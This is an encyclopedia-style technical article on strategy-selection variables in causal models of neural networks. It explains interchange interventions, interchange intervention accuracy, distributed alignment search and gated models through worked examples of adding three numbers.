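# Strategy-selection variables in high-level causal models of neural networks

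## Causal models of neural networks and how they are tested

In a simplified causal model of a neural network, a strategy-selection variable, or selection variable, determines which of several algorithms produces the output for a given input. Researchers use such models in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained neural networks into algorithms a person can follow. They propose a high-level model, which is a small causal model of an algorithm, as a description of what the network computes, then test it by experimenting on the network's internal activations. The simplest high-level models contain one algorithm for all inputs. But a network may solve some inputs one way and the rest another way, and a selection variable lets researchers include that choice in the model.

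The tests are based on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully simplifies a complicated one. Scientists have also applied it to weather patterns, human brains and epidemics. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that neural networks suit the theory unusually well because a researcher can measure and set every internal quantity exactly.

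### Algorithms and networks as causal models

A deterministic causal model consists of variables and mechanisms. Each variable has a range of possible values, and its mechanism is a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. A variable Y is a parent of X if changing only Y can change the value that X's mechanism computes, so the mechanisms determine which arrows appear in the model's diagram. Input variables have no parents, output variables are not parents of any variable, and the rest are intermediate variables. In an acyclic model, no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, so the values of the input variables determine the values of all the others.

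Take the task of adding three whole numbers X, Y and Z. One algorithm adds the first two and then the third:

$$P_{XY} = X + Y, \qquad O = P_{XY} + Z$$

Another starts from the other end:

$$P_{YZ} = Y + Z, \qquad O = X + P_{YZ}$$

Each is a causal model with three inputs, one intermediate variable and an output O. Both return the same sum on every input, for example 14 on (4, 2, 8), so testing a network's sums alone cannot show which model it uses.

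The XY-first and YZ-first models compute the same function but differ under intervention. A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If a researcher fixes $P_{XY}$ at 7 while the input is (4, 2, 8), the XY-first model returns 7 + 8 = 15, regardless of the values of X and Y. The YZ-first model has no such variable to fix. The two models therefore represent different hypotheses about what happens inside the computation.

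A neural network fits the same definition. Its variables are the inputs, the activation of each neuron and the outputs, and each neuron's mechanism is a weighted sum followed by an activation function. In a sense, a complete causal account of any network already exists, but it consists of weight matrices and long vectors of real numbers, which give a reader little insight into why the network gives its answers. So it is useful to ask whether a model with only a few variables captures the same causal structure.

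To pose that question precisely, a researcher needs an alignment, the proposed match between high-level variables and parts of the network. An alignment assigns each high-level variable its own set of neurons, together with a function that translates the activations of those neurons into a value of the variable. It may leave many neurons out. The high-level model H is a causal abstraction of the network L under this alignment if, for every input x and every intervention that fixes aligned neurons I at values i,

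$$\tau(L_{I \leftarrow i}(x)) = H_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}(\tau(x))$$

where τ is the translation from network to high-level model. The left side intervenes on the network and translates the result. The right side translates the input and the intervention first, and then runs the high-level model. Abstraction holds when both routes arrive at the same place.

### Interchange interventions

The equation does not specify which values to use when fixing a variable. Most settings of a neuron never occur on any real input and correspond to nothing in the algorithm. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by taking the value from a second input, called the source, while the model processes the original input, called the base. The researcher runs the model on the source and records the value of the chosen variable, then runs the model on the base with that variable held at the recorded value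 and lets everything downstream recompute.

Suppose the base input is (4, 2, 8), which sums to 14, and the source input is (3, 9, 5), which sums to 17. On the source, $P_{XY}$ is 3 + 9 = 12. Replacing the base's value of $P_{XY}$ with 12 gives a total of 12 + 8 = 20, which is neither input's original total.

The parallel experiment on a network tests the hypothesis that a particular set of neurons plays the role of $P_{XY}$. The researcher records the neurons' activations on (3, 9, 5), substitutes them while the network processes (4, 2, 8), and reads the answer. An answer of 20 supports the hypothesis. The answer would be 4 + 14 = 18 if the neurons carried Y + Z, 17 if they carried the finished total, and 14 if the rest of the network did not use them.

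*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) uses three-number addition to explain why interchange interventions are a better test than probing, in which a researcher trains a small additional model to read some quantity off the activations. In the paper's example, a network has three hidden units, one each for X + Y, X + Y + Z, and Z, and its output depends only on the unit that holds the full sum. A probe would recover X + Y perfectly, but an interchange intervention on the unit that holds X + Y would show that it has no effect on the output.

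With a small network, a researcher can test every combination of base and source inputs. Geiger and colleagues (2025) did this with a network whose weights they set by hand to solve hierarchical equality, a task in which the input is two pairs of shapes and the answer is True if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. Their high-level model has an intermediate variable for each pair. With three shapes and four positions, there are 81 possible inputs. That gives 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping one intermediate variable, and 531,441 for swapping both from separate sources. The network and the high-level model gave the same output for every combination.

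Trained networks rarely agree so completely with a simple algorithm, and researchers therefore report a proportion. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the high-level model give the same output. For a single intermediate variable P, aligned with a part $\Pi_P$ of the network,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\, L_{\Pi_P \leftarrow s}(b) = H_{P \leftarrow s}(b) \,\right]$$

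Here D is a set of pairs (b, s), where b is a base and s is a source. $H_{P \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the high-level model's output on the base when P is set to the value it takes on the source, and $L_{\Pi_P \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on the base after the matching swap of activations. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. What counts as agreement depends on the task, as *PLOT* (2026) notes in its version of the definition.

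IIA depends on which base and source inputs are paired. If every base is its own source, swaps change nothing and IIA only measures whether the network and the causal model give the same outputs for the same inputs. With distinct sources it is a stricter measure, because a network can have perfect accuracy on its task and imperfect IIA, as a post by the Stanford AI Lab stresses. It is still weaker than full causal abstraction, because interchange interventions can only set internal states to values that some real input produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) gives this restricted case its own definition.

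### Learning an alignment

Testing a causal model this way requires first finding the neurons that represent each variable. Early studies searched for them by brute force over groups of neurons, which fails when a network spreads a variable across neurons that also carry other information. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this failure with a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. The network's weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two hidden units holds a mixture of both, and it outputs True when the units sum to more than 1.8.

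The units hold −0.34 and 0.94 on the input (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 on (1, 1). Suppose a researcher aligns the first unit with the first input and copies its value from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1). The algorithm should now output True, since both of its arguments are true, but the units add up to only 1.54 and the network outputs False. If the researcher instead undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and then reapplies the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs True, because the variable is encoded along a direction that doesn't match any single neuron.

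Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced in that paper, learns the direction from data. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of dimensions k. For each pair of base and source, DAS replaces the base's activation vector $h_b$ with

$$h_b + R^{\top} R\,(h_s - h_b)$$

where $h_s$ is the activation vector on the source and the k rows of R are orthogonal vectors of length one. This puts the source's activations into the k-dimensional subspace that those rows span and leaves the rest of the base's vector alone. The network then finishes its computation from the altered vector. The high-level model supplies the training label, the output it gives under the same swap, which is 20 for the pair worked above. The loss is the cross-entropy between that label and the network's output, and gradient descent lowers it by adjusting R alone. The weights of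 the network and the high-level model stay frozen throughout, so training can only look for a subspace that already plays the role of the variable.

Learned alignments can score much higher than those found by searching neuron by neuron. On a trained network for hierarchical equality with 16 neurons per layer, Geiger and colleagues reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer for the model with a variable for each pair. The best alignment from their brute-force search scored 0.60, and the neuron-aligned match closest to the learned one scored 0.73. They also tested a high-level model whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object. This model also solves the task, but its IIA with the same settings was 0.52, about chance for a task with two answers.

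Such comparisons matter because DAS optimises for high IIA and will use any structure in the network that raises it. Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on untrained networks with random weights. It could not raise IIA in small networks, but it did in networks whose hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than the input. Later work, including *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) and *Parasite Features* (2026), has raised further doubts about what a high IIA proves.

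### What an intermediate score means

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied DAS to the addition of three numbers between 1 and 10. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, until it solved the task perfectly. They tested seven high-level models at each layer, each with an intermediate variable that held one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the full total.

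The variables for single numbers aligned well up to layer 4, which suggests that the network had not yet added anything. At layer 11 only the variable for the full total aligned well. That variable scored perfectly at every layer, but it doesn't show how the network arrives at the sum. Between layers 4 and 11, the variables for sums of two numbers reached only intermediate scores. $P_{XY}$ scored higher than $P_{YZ}$, which Pîslar and colleagues attribute to the direction of attention in GPT-2, since the network has access to X but not yet to Z when it processes Y.

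An IIA of 70% for $P_{XY}$ in one of these layers would not be enough to tell whether the XY-first model is mostly right or a completely misleading account of the network, a question Pîslar and colleagues raise.

Some of the missing 30% may be noise. A network that gets an input wrong will also tend to fail the swaps that involve that input, so *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) discards such inputs before testing. The fine-tuned GPT-2 makes no errors on addition, so such errors can't explain the missing 30%, but the search for a subspace may have missed the best one.

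The hypothesis may also be wrong. This is more plausible when a wrong hypothesis would often agree with the network by accident. On a task with two answers, guessing already scores about 50%, so 70% is weak support. Accidental agreement is less likely in addition, where there are 28 possible totals. If the aligned part of the network carried Y + Z, the XY-first model would still match the network whenever X − Z was the same in base and source, but this is true of only about 7% of randomly drawn pairs. A hypothesis that wrong would be unlikely to score 70%. That score could more easily arise if the aligned part carried something close to X + Y.

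A hypothesis may also be right on only some inputs. Li and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small after training it to compute "(A and B) or C" from three true-or-false conditions. DAS aligned the final answer with a location in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78. They grouped the inputs by whether swaps between them worked in both directions. In the group where the alignment held, "A and B" was nearly always false, which makes the answer the same as C. The layer 7 location carried C, which is enough to give the answer on those inputs but not on the others. The failures followed a clear rule across individual pairs of inputs, although they looked like noise in the average IIA.

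Average IIA can also understate the share of inputs on which a hypothesis holds. If the XY-first model is right on a share p of the inputs, and a swap succeeds only when the base and source are both in that share, then random pairs give an IIA of p². A score of 70% would mean the model is right on about 84% of the inputs.

Pîslar and colleagues interpret the intermediate scores in GPT-2's middle layers as a sign that the network adds different pairs of numbers first on different inputs, so they divide the inputs among several high-level models. The layer averages alone do not establish this, since a network that carried a blend of several sums on every input could also produce intermediate scores. But if GPT-2 does add X and Y first on some inputs and Y and Z first on others, a description of it has to include what decides between them, and experiments can test whether any part of the network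 represents that decision.

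## What a selection variable is

A high-level model that contains a selection variable, S, is a gated model. It has several branches, each with its own intermediate variables, and S determines which branch produces the output. For an input x and branches numbered j = 1, 2 and so on, the mechanisms are

$$S = g(x), \qquad V_j = f_j(x), \qquad O = h_S(V_S, x)$$

The rule g assigns each input a value of S. The function $f_j$ computes $V_j$, the intermediate variables of branch j. The function $h_j$ then computes an answer from $V_j$ and any parts of the input the branch still needs. The output O is the answer from the selected branch alone.

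The two orders of adding three numbers make a small gated model. Branch 1 adds X and Y first, branch 2 adds Y and Z first, and the size of X determines which one the model uses:

$$S = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } X \le 5 \\ 2 & \text{if } X > 5 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad O = \begin{cases} P_{XY} + Z & \text{if } S = 1 \\ X + P_{YZ} & \text{if } S = 2 \end{cases}$$

On the input (4, 2, 8), S is 1 and the model computes 6 + 8 = 14. On (9, 1, 6), S is 2 and the model computes 9 + 7 = 16. The threshold of 5 is an arbitrary choice for this example, not a finding about GPT-2.

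A researcher who proposes this as a description of a network claims that the network uses different algorithms on different inputs, that g correctly predicts which algorithm it uses on each input, and that one part of the network encodes the choice and the output depends on that part.

The rule g explains something only if it is much shorter than a list of all 1,000 inputs with their branch numbers, and also predicts the branch for inputs that the researcher did not use to find it. A deterministic network does the same thing every time it processes a given input, so some rule will always fit, even if it is only that list.

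Even if g gives the correct choice for every input, the network may have no part that carries that choice. A network could test whether X is at most 5 in two separate places, once to switch $P_{XY}$ on and once to switch $P_{YZ}$ off. The two tests would always agree on ordinary inputs, but a researcher who altered only one would leave both branches on or both off, because neither test controls the whole choice. In a gated model, the output's mechanism must take the choice from S and may not test the size of X separately.

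### Late and early selection

As defined so far, every branch runs on every input, and S only determines which result the model uses. This is late selection. On (4, 2, 8) the model has both $P_{XY} = 6$ and $P_{YZ} = 10$, and the 10 goes unused. In early selection, S acts before the branches have done their work, and the variables of the other branches take a null value, written ∅:

$$V_j = \begin{cases} f_j(x) & \text{if } S = j \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad O = h_S(V_S, x)$$

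For the input (4, 2, 8), $P_{YZ}$ is now ∅ instead of 10. In a diagram of the late-selection model, S has an arrow only to O. Early selection adds an arrow from S to each branch. Pîslar and colleagues use null values in the same way when they divide inputs among several models, but their equations test the input directly and contain no S.

Both versions give the same answer on every input, but a researcher can tell them apart by checking whether the unused result is present. Suppose the source is (4, 2, 8), the base is (9, 1, 6), and the researcher replaces the base's $P_{YZ}$ with the source's. The late-selection model outputs 9 + 10 = 19. In the early-selection model, $P_{YZ}$ has no number on that source, so there is nothing to add. If the network outputs 19, it evidently had Y + Z available on (4, 2, 8), even though its output for that input did not depend on the sum.

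An early-selection hypothesis has to specify which of a real network's activations count as null, for example those close to zero in the subspace aligned with $P_{YZ}$. A standard transformer performs the same matrix multiplications on every input, so it never skips a branch, and its activations always have numerical values.

### Dependence that comes and goes

In both versions, S changes which variables the output depends on. The table gives the gated model's output when a researcher fixes one of the two partial sums at 12.

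| Input | S | No intervention | $P_{XY}$ fixed at 12 | $P_{YZ}$ fixed at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 8) | 1 | 14 | 20 | 14 |
| (9, 1, 6) | 2 | 16 | 16 | 21 |

$P_{YZ}$ affects the output only when S = 2, and $P_{XY}$ only when S = 1. An ordinary causal diagram does not show this dependence on S. Geiger and colleagues count a variable as a parent if it matters in even one setting, so $P_{YZ}$ has an arrow to O even though it makes no difference on half of the inputs.

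The statistical name for this pattern is context-specific independence. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, a paper that first appeared in 1996, defined it for diagrams of random variables in which each variable has a table of probabilities given its parents. A is independent of B in the context c, given some other variables D, if

$$P(A \mid B, D, c) = P(A \mid D, c) \quad \text{whenever } P(B, D, c) > 0$$

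A context is a particular value of some variable, such as S = 1. An arrow is vacuous in a context if the parent makes no difference to the child there. Deleting the vacuous arrows leaves only the dependencies that hold in that context. For the gated model, this gives the XY-first model when S = 1 and the YZ-first model when S = 2.

Boutilier and colleagues also describe what amounts to late selection. They replace a variable that has a true-or-false parent A with two variables, one for its value when A is true and one for its value when A is false. A "multiplexer" then copies one of the two, depending on A. This can save a lot of space. For example, if a variable depends on two of its other parents when A is true and on a different two when A is false, its original table has 32 entries. The split version needs two four-entry tables, plus eight fixed entries for the multiplexer.

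But a definition in terms of probabilities can't identify the active branch in the addition example. X, Z and $P_{XY}$ together determine $P_{YZ}$, so we never observe what would happen if they stayed the same and $P_{YZ}$ changed. The equation above therefore holds when S = 2 as well as when S = 1, and $P_{YZ}$ looks irrelevant in both contexts. Only an intervention can set $P_{YZ}$ to a value that the input would not give it, like the 12 in the table. Quantities inside a network are often functions of one another in this way, so the claim that a dependence disappears when S = 1 has to be a claim about interventions.

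### Gates

Minka and Winn (2008), in *Gates*, introduced a notation that makes such switches visible. They start from factor graphs, which represent a probability distribution as a product of factors that each involve a few variables. A gate is a box around part of the graph, and a selector variable c turns it on by taking a particular value, called the key. The gate raises the factors inside it to a power that depends on c:

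$$\Big(\prod_i f_i(x)\Big)^{\delta(c = \text{key})}$$

The exponent is 1 if c equals the key and 0 otherwise, so a gate that is off multiplies the distribution by 1 and has no influence.

When a gate is off, the variables inside it take a default value of false or zero, much like the null value in early selection. In one example, the gate contains a genetic variant's contribution to a trait such as height. When the gate is off, the contribution is zero and only background variation explains the trait. Minka and Winn contrast gates with a "pick" factor, which is closer to late selection because the model generates every alternative and then copies one to the output. Models with gates and models with a pick factor can describe the same mixture, but they give different results under approximate inference.

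Winn (2012), in *Causality with Gates*, applied the notation to interventions. Each variable a researcher might set has two gates and a selector. One gate contains the variable's ordinary mechanism, the other contains the value the researcher imposes, and the selector indicates which applies. Winn derived the three rules of do-calculus, Judea Pearl's system for reasoning about interventions, from these graphs. The selection variable S plays a similar role in a gated model, but both of its alternatives are mechanisms of the system itself.

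Peña and Bendtsen (2016), in *Causal Effect Identification in Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs and Gated Models*, use the term "gated model" a little differently, for a set of complete causal graphs joined by gates that state when each one applies. In one of their examples, the arrow from T to C disappears when an intervention sets W above 100. In that context, a researcher can work out the effects of intervening on T from observational data, which the single graph for all contexts does not allow. The condition on W corresponds to the rule g. However, no variable in either graph stores whether the condition is met, so a researcher could not run the experiment that a selection variable makes possible, which is to change the choice of graph while leaving W as it is.

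### When the system computes its own regime

A regime indicator is a variable that marks which of several mechanisms is in force. In much of statistics, the investigator sets its value from outside the model. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) treats it as a parameter that specifies which probability distribution applies, such as the one for passive observation or for a certain treatment strategy. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012), which traces the idea to work by Pearl in 1993, also gives regime indicators no distribution of their own, and *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) does not require them to be random.

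S differs from these indicators because the network computes it from the input. Every input with S = 2 also has X above 5, so a difference between the two groups of inputs could be due to S or to X itself. Winn raises a similar problem for health records, in which doctors chose each treatment based on what they knew about the patient. Running more inputs through the network does not help, because each input always has the same value of S. The researcher has to give S a value that conflicts with the input, which swapping S between two inputs can do.

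Günther, Popescu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables*, studied indicators that depend on other variables in the same system. In their main example, there is a feedback between heat and soil moisture only when the soil is dry, and rain can make dry soil wet. They note that other researchers also call such indicators "selection variables", using the term in a broader sense that does not require a choice between algorithms for one task.

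Analyzing one regime at a time can introduce selection bias. If two variables both influence the indicator, they become correlated within a regime even if they are otherwise unrelated. The threshold on X avoids this because only X determines S. But suppose S were 1 whenever X + Y is at most 10. Among those inputs, X must be 1 if Y is 9. A researcher who probed the network only on those inputs could partly predict Y from activations that encode only X, and wrongly conclude that the activations also encode Y.

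It is also easy to mistake a mechanism that happens to be inactive for one that S has disconnected. Günther and colleagues compare two systems in which a variable B depends on T in one regime but not in the other. With R as the indicator and q as some function, the systems are

$$B = R \cdot q(T) + \text{noise} \qquad \text{and} \qquad B = \max(T, T_0) + \text{noise}$$

In the system on the left, T has no influence on B when R = 0. The equation on the right does not contain R, but R is 0 mostly when T is small, and T is then nearly always below $T_0$, so the maximum is just $T_0$. Data collected when R = 0 would therefore show no dependence on T in either system. If a researcher raised T above $T_0$ while R stayed at 0, B would change only in the system on the right.

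This matters for neural networks because the ReLU, a common activation function, is also a maximum. It returns the larger of its input and zero. So a network can stop responding to a quantity on some inputs without having a selection variable. To rule this out, a researcher has to move the supposedly disconnected quantity outside its usual range for those inputs and check that the output still doesn't change.

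### Variables that resemble S

A task variable, such as the sign in "7 + 2" or "7 − 2", determines which function the network should compute, so the correct answer changes with it. The selection variable S determines how the network computes that function. A researcher can separate the two by using only prompts with a plus sign, which keeps the task variable constant while S can still take both values.

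A network may also represent whether X is at most 5 as an ordinary feature that does not control anything. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in the activations that carries this fact and, on the input (4, 2, 8), sets it to its value for large X while fixing $P_{YZ}$ at 12. The answer becomes 4 + 12 = 16 if the direction carries S, but stays at 14 if it is an ordinary feature, because $P_{YZ}$ remains irrelevant.

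In a statistical mixture model, a latent label says which of several distributions a data point came from. The label is random, so if two bell curves overlap, two identical data points can come from different curves, and an observer can only infer a probability for each curve. S, by contrast, is the same every time a network processes (4, 2, 8), because g returns one value per input. A researcher may still be unsure what that value is. Winn's *Modelling with gates* shows how to represent this kind of uncertainty with a selector variable and infer which of several alternative processes produced the data. In the genetics example, the selector has a single unknown value that applies to all the individuals in the dataset, whereas S varies from one input to the next.

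The part of a language model most similar to S is the router in a mixture-of-experts architecture, a built-in component that sends each token of text to a few of the model's many subnetworks, or experts. A router chooses between parts of the network, but different experts may use the same algorithm. Suppose a researcher processes (4, 2, 8) with the experts the router would normally choose for (9, 1, 6). If the answer still depends on $P_{XY}$ and not on $P_{YZ}$, both groups of experts add X and Y first, and the router's choice between them is not S.

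### Why S matters for interpretability

A component's role can differ between branches. Suppose a network follows the gated model with late selection, and a researcher tests it only on inputs in which X is at most 5. Swaps of $P_{XY}$ would succeed every time, and the XY-first model would seem to describe the network completely. But when X is above 5, the same component has no effect on the answer. A probe would not reveal the mistake, because with late selection the component still holds X + Y on those inputs.

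Negative results can mislead in the same way. As long as X is at most 5, removing $P_{YZ}$ makes no difference, so the researcher might leave it out of the description or even delete it from the network to save computation. The network would then fail on inputs like (9, 1, 6).

Testing on all inputs would show that something is wrong with the XY-first model, but not what. With bases and sources drawn at random from the 1,000 inputs, swaps of $P_{XY}$ would match that model about 53% of the time. They would always match when the base has X at most 5. For the other bases, they would match only when the base and the source have the same X + Y, which happens about 7% of the time. Sorting the bases by S would separate the two groups.

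## What it means to swap the selection variable between two inputs

An interchange intervention on S gives a counterfactual, namely the output for the base if the source's algorithm had processed it. Let $A_j(x)$ be the answer that branch j gives on input x, whether or not the model normally uses branch j for x. Then

$$H_{S \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{g(s)}(b)$$

The source s determines the branch, and the base b supplies everything else.

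In one example, the base is (4, 2, 8) and the source is (9, 1, 1). The base has S = 1, so the model normally computes 6 + 8 = 14. The source has S = 2. Swapping that value into the base makes the model add 2 and 8 first and compute 4 + 10 = 14. The swap does not use the source's answer, 11.

### When the swap carries more than the choice

In a network, the researcher swaps activations, which may carry other information along with S. If the swapped part also held Y + Z, the source would supply 1 + 1 = 2 and the network would output 4 + 2 = 6. If it held the finished total, the network would output 11. Both outputs differ from what the source's algorithm would give for the base.

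A search for S is more likely to pick up the whole answer, and not only the choice of strategy, when the subspace is large. In their fine-tuned GPT-2, Pîslar and colleagues found a 256-dimensional subspace at every layer that carried the full total, so a search for S with that many dimensions could pick up the total too. A smaller subspace is safer, but even one or two dimensions can hold more information than the choice of strategy.

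An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how. They use it to illustrate how to simplify a causal model step by step. A network with three hidden units computes the larger of two positive numbers:

$$Y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad Y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad Y_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad Z = \tfrac{1}{2}(Y_1 + Y_2 + Y_3)$$

A simplified model of the network has a single intermediate variable, $Y^*$, which is 1 if $x_1 \ge x_2$ and 0 otherwise. The model returns $x_1$ if $Y^* = 1$ and $x_2$ if $Y^* = 0$.

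The network and the simplified model agree on every ordinary input, but not under a swap. Let the base be (3, 8) and the source (6, 3). The source has $Y^* = 1$, and copying that value into the base run makes the simplified model return the base's first number, 3. In the network, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ together correspond to $Y^*$. Copying their source values, 3 and 0, into the base run makes the network output ½(3 + 0 + 11) = 7, which doesn't appear in either input. The outputs differ because $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ encode the size of the difference between the two input numbers as well as its direction, and the network's output depends on both.

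In the simplified model, swapping $Y^*$ between inputs on which it differs always changes the output, unless the base's two numbers are equal. This is because returning the first number is not a general method for finding the larger one. In a gated model, each branch may be a complete method for the task, in which case swapping S does not change the output.

### Why a useless alignment can score 100%

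Both orders of addition give the right total on all 1,000 inputs, so in the gated model, swapping S never changes the output, whatever the base and source. Swapping a part of the network that has no effect on the output doesn't change it either, so aligning S with such a part gives an IIA of 100% as long as the network adds correctly.

DAS makes this worse, because its training label for each pair is then the base input's own total. Gradient descent therefore favours any subspace that can be swapped without changing the answer, whether or not it encodes S.

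The formal definition of an alignment rules out only some of these cases. Geiger and colleagues construct the translation from activations to high-level values by running inputs through both models. The construction fails if two inputs produce the same activations but different values of S, so S can't align with a subspace that never varies. But a subspace can vary with S and still have no effect on the rest of the network.

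Swapping S can change the output only if the branches give different outputs on some inputs. Suppose that branch 2 cannot represent partial sums above 16 and stores 16 instead. On the base input (4, 9, 10), the model uses branch 1 and returns 13 + 10 = 23. With S swapped in from (9, 1, 1), it uses branch 2, which stores 9 + 10 as 16, and returns 4 + 16 = 20. An inert alignment would leave the answer at 23, so this pair of inputs can detect such an alignment.

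For two branches and a network that follows the gated model, an inert alignment fails only on pairs where the swap should bring in the other branch and that branch gives a different answer for the base:

$$\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{inert}} = 1 - \Pr\big[\,S(b) \neq S(s) \ \text{and}\ A_1(b) \neq A_2(b)\,\big]$$

Suppose that the base and source are independent random inputs, that a share q of inputs has S = 1, and that the branches disagree on a share d of inputs regardless of S. Then the formula becomes

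$$\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{inert}} = 1 - 2q(1-q)\,d$$

The faulty branch 2 fits these assumptions exactly. Half the inputs have X at most 5, so q is 0.5. Of the 100 combinations of Y and Z, 10 add up to more than 16, so d is 0.1. An inert alignment scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 95%.

If 90% of inputs had S = 1, the score would rise to 98.2%, because a random base and source would differ in S less often. Even if the branches disagreed on every input, an inert alignment would score at least 50%.

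When doing nothing scores 95%, a real selection variable can raise the score by at most 5 percentage points, and an imperfect alignment with a real one can score below 95%. Suppose a researcher finds a subspace that does carry S, and swapping it succeeds on 80% of the pairs where the answer should change but spoils 6% of the answers that should stay the same. The IIA is then 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.94 = 93.3%, which is below the score for doing nothing.

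The score should therefore include only informative pairs, where the high-level model predicts that the intervention changes the output. On these pairs, the imperfect alignment scores 80% and the inert one scores 0. With the faulty branch 2, only 5% of random pairs are informative, so it is more efficient to construct informative pairs by choosing bases with Y + Z above 16 and sources on the other side of the threshold for X. Pairs with the same value of S are still useful for checking that swaps don't change answers that should stay the same, but this check should be scored separately because averaging the two kinds of pair hides failures on the informative pairs.

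Informative pairs can exist even if the network never makes a mistake. With the original threshold on X, a network with the faulty branch gets 5% of totals wrong. But suppose that S sends an input to branch 2 only if X is above 5 and Y + Z is at most 16. The network then adds every input correctly, because branch 2 never receives an input with Y + Z above 16. Swapping S = 2 into a run on (4, 9, 10) would still produce 20 instead of 23, a mistake the network never makes without the swap. An inert alignment would score 95.5% on random pairs.

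However, perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee that such pairs exist. If neither order of addition has a fault, both give the same answer on every input. No pair is then informative when only S is swapped, so the researcher has to change something else at the same time.

### Swapping S and a partial sum together

Geiger and colleagues define interchange interventions for any number of sources, as long as each source supplies different variables. A joint interchange intervention on a gated model can take S from one input and a branch variable from another input, called the content source. If the output depends on $P_{YZ}$ only when S = 2, the swapped-in value of S should determine whether swapping $P_{YZ}$ can change the output.

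Let the base be (4, 2, 8), the source for S be (9, 1, 1), and the content source be (3, 9, 5). With late selection, the content source supplies $P_{XY} = 12$ and $P_{YZ} = 14$. The gated model predicts these outputs:

| Value of S | No partial sum swapped | $P_{XY}$ from (3, 9, 5) | $P_{YZ}$ from (3, 9, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, as on the base | 14 | 20 | 14 |
| 2, from (9, 1, 1) | 14 | 14 | 18 |

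The column without a partial sum shows the difficulty again, since 14 appears in both rows. In the other two columns, the output depends on S. An inert alignment for S would produce the top row both times. It would match the bottom row by chance only if the base and the content source had the same partial sum, which happens for about 7% of random content sources.

Under these joint interventions, a prediction can test S even if it equals the base's original answer. With S = 2 and $P_{XY}$ both swapped in, the gated model returns 14, the same as with no intervention. Swapping only $P_{XY}$ would return 20. A joint intervention is informative about S if its predicted output differs from the prediction for the same intervention without the swap of S.

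The researcher needs to test both partial sums because the patch, the set of activations copied in, might turn branch 2 on without turning branch 1 off. The output might then respond to $P_{YZ}$ as predicted but still respond to $P_{XY}$. This could happen if the network checks the size of X in two places and the patch covers only one of them.

The researcher also has to know where the partial sums are. An output other than 18 in the last cell could mean that the alignment for either S or $P_{YZ}$ is wrong. To tell which, the researcher can first swap $P_{YZ}$ alone on bases that already have S = 2, such as (9, 1, 6). If those swaps work and the joint ones don't, the alignment for S is probably wrong.

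Using three different inputs also exposes other mistakes. In this example S depends only on X, so a subspace found in a search for S could easily contain X too. Swapping both S and X would give 9 + 14 = 23 in the last cell. If the patch for S carried its source's total, the result would be 11. A result of 17 would suggest that the patch for $P_{YZ}$ had carried the content source's total.

The input that supplies S should also vary. In the gated model, (9, 1, 1) and (7, 10, 3) both give S = 2, so using one instead of the other as the source makes no difference. If swaps worked from inputs with X = 9 but not from inputs with X = 7, the network would be using a finer distinction than a choice between two branches.

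### Swapping a null value

Joint interventions are harder under early selection. The content source (3, 9, 5) has S = 1, so its $P_{YZ}$ is null. The researcher could instead use (8, 9, 5), which has S = 2 and the same Y + Z.

Alternatively, the researcher can use a recursive interchange intervention, which Geiger and colleagues also define. It records the value a variable takes during another intervention. They first run (3, 9, 5) with S set to 2, so branch 2 runs and gives $P_{YZ} = 14$. The researcher then sets $P_{YZ}$ to 14 in the run on the base. In a network, this works only if the first intervention comes early enough for the branch to respond to it.

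A researcher can also swap in the null value. With (9, 1, 1) as the base and $P_{YZ}$ taken from (4, 2, 8), the late-selection model returns 9 + 10 = 19, but the early-selection model has to compute 9 + ∅.

One response is to treat the result as undefined, because the equation for the output was written for numbers. The early-selection model then makes no prediction for this swap. Another response is to forbid the swap. Pîslar and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring swaps only between inputs they assigned to the same algorithm. Both responses remove the pairs on which early and late selection differ, those with S = 2 for the base and S = 1 for the source. Such pairs are a quarter of all random pairs in this example.

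A researcher who forbids the swap also makes a weaker claim than that the model is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that the standard form of causal abstraction automatically covers every interchange intervention, because each swapped value occurs on some input. This includes interventions that swap in activations that count as null.

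It is better to let the null value predict a breakdown. Geiger and colleagues handle null values this way in a causal model of bubble sort, an algorithm that sorts a list by repeatedly comparing neighbouring items. Their model has room for lists of any length, so many of its variables go unused and take the null value. Any comparison with a null value returns null. By the same convention, 9 + ∅ is ∅, so the early-selection model predicts that the network will not give a proper total.

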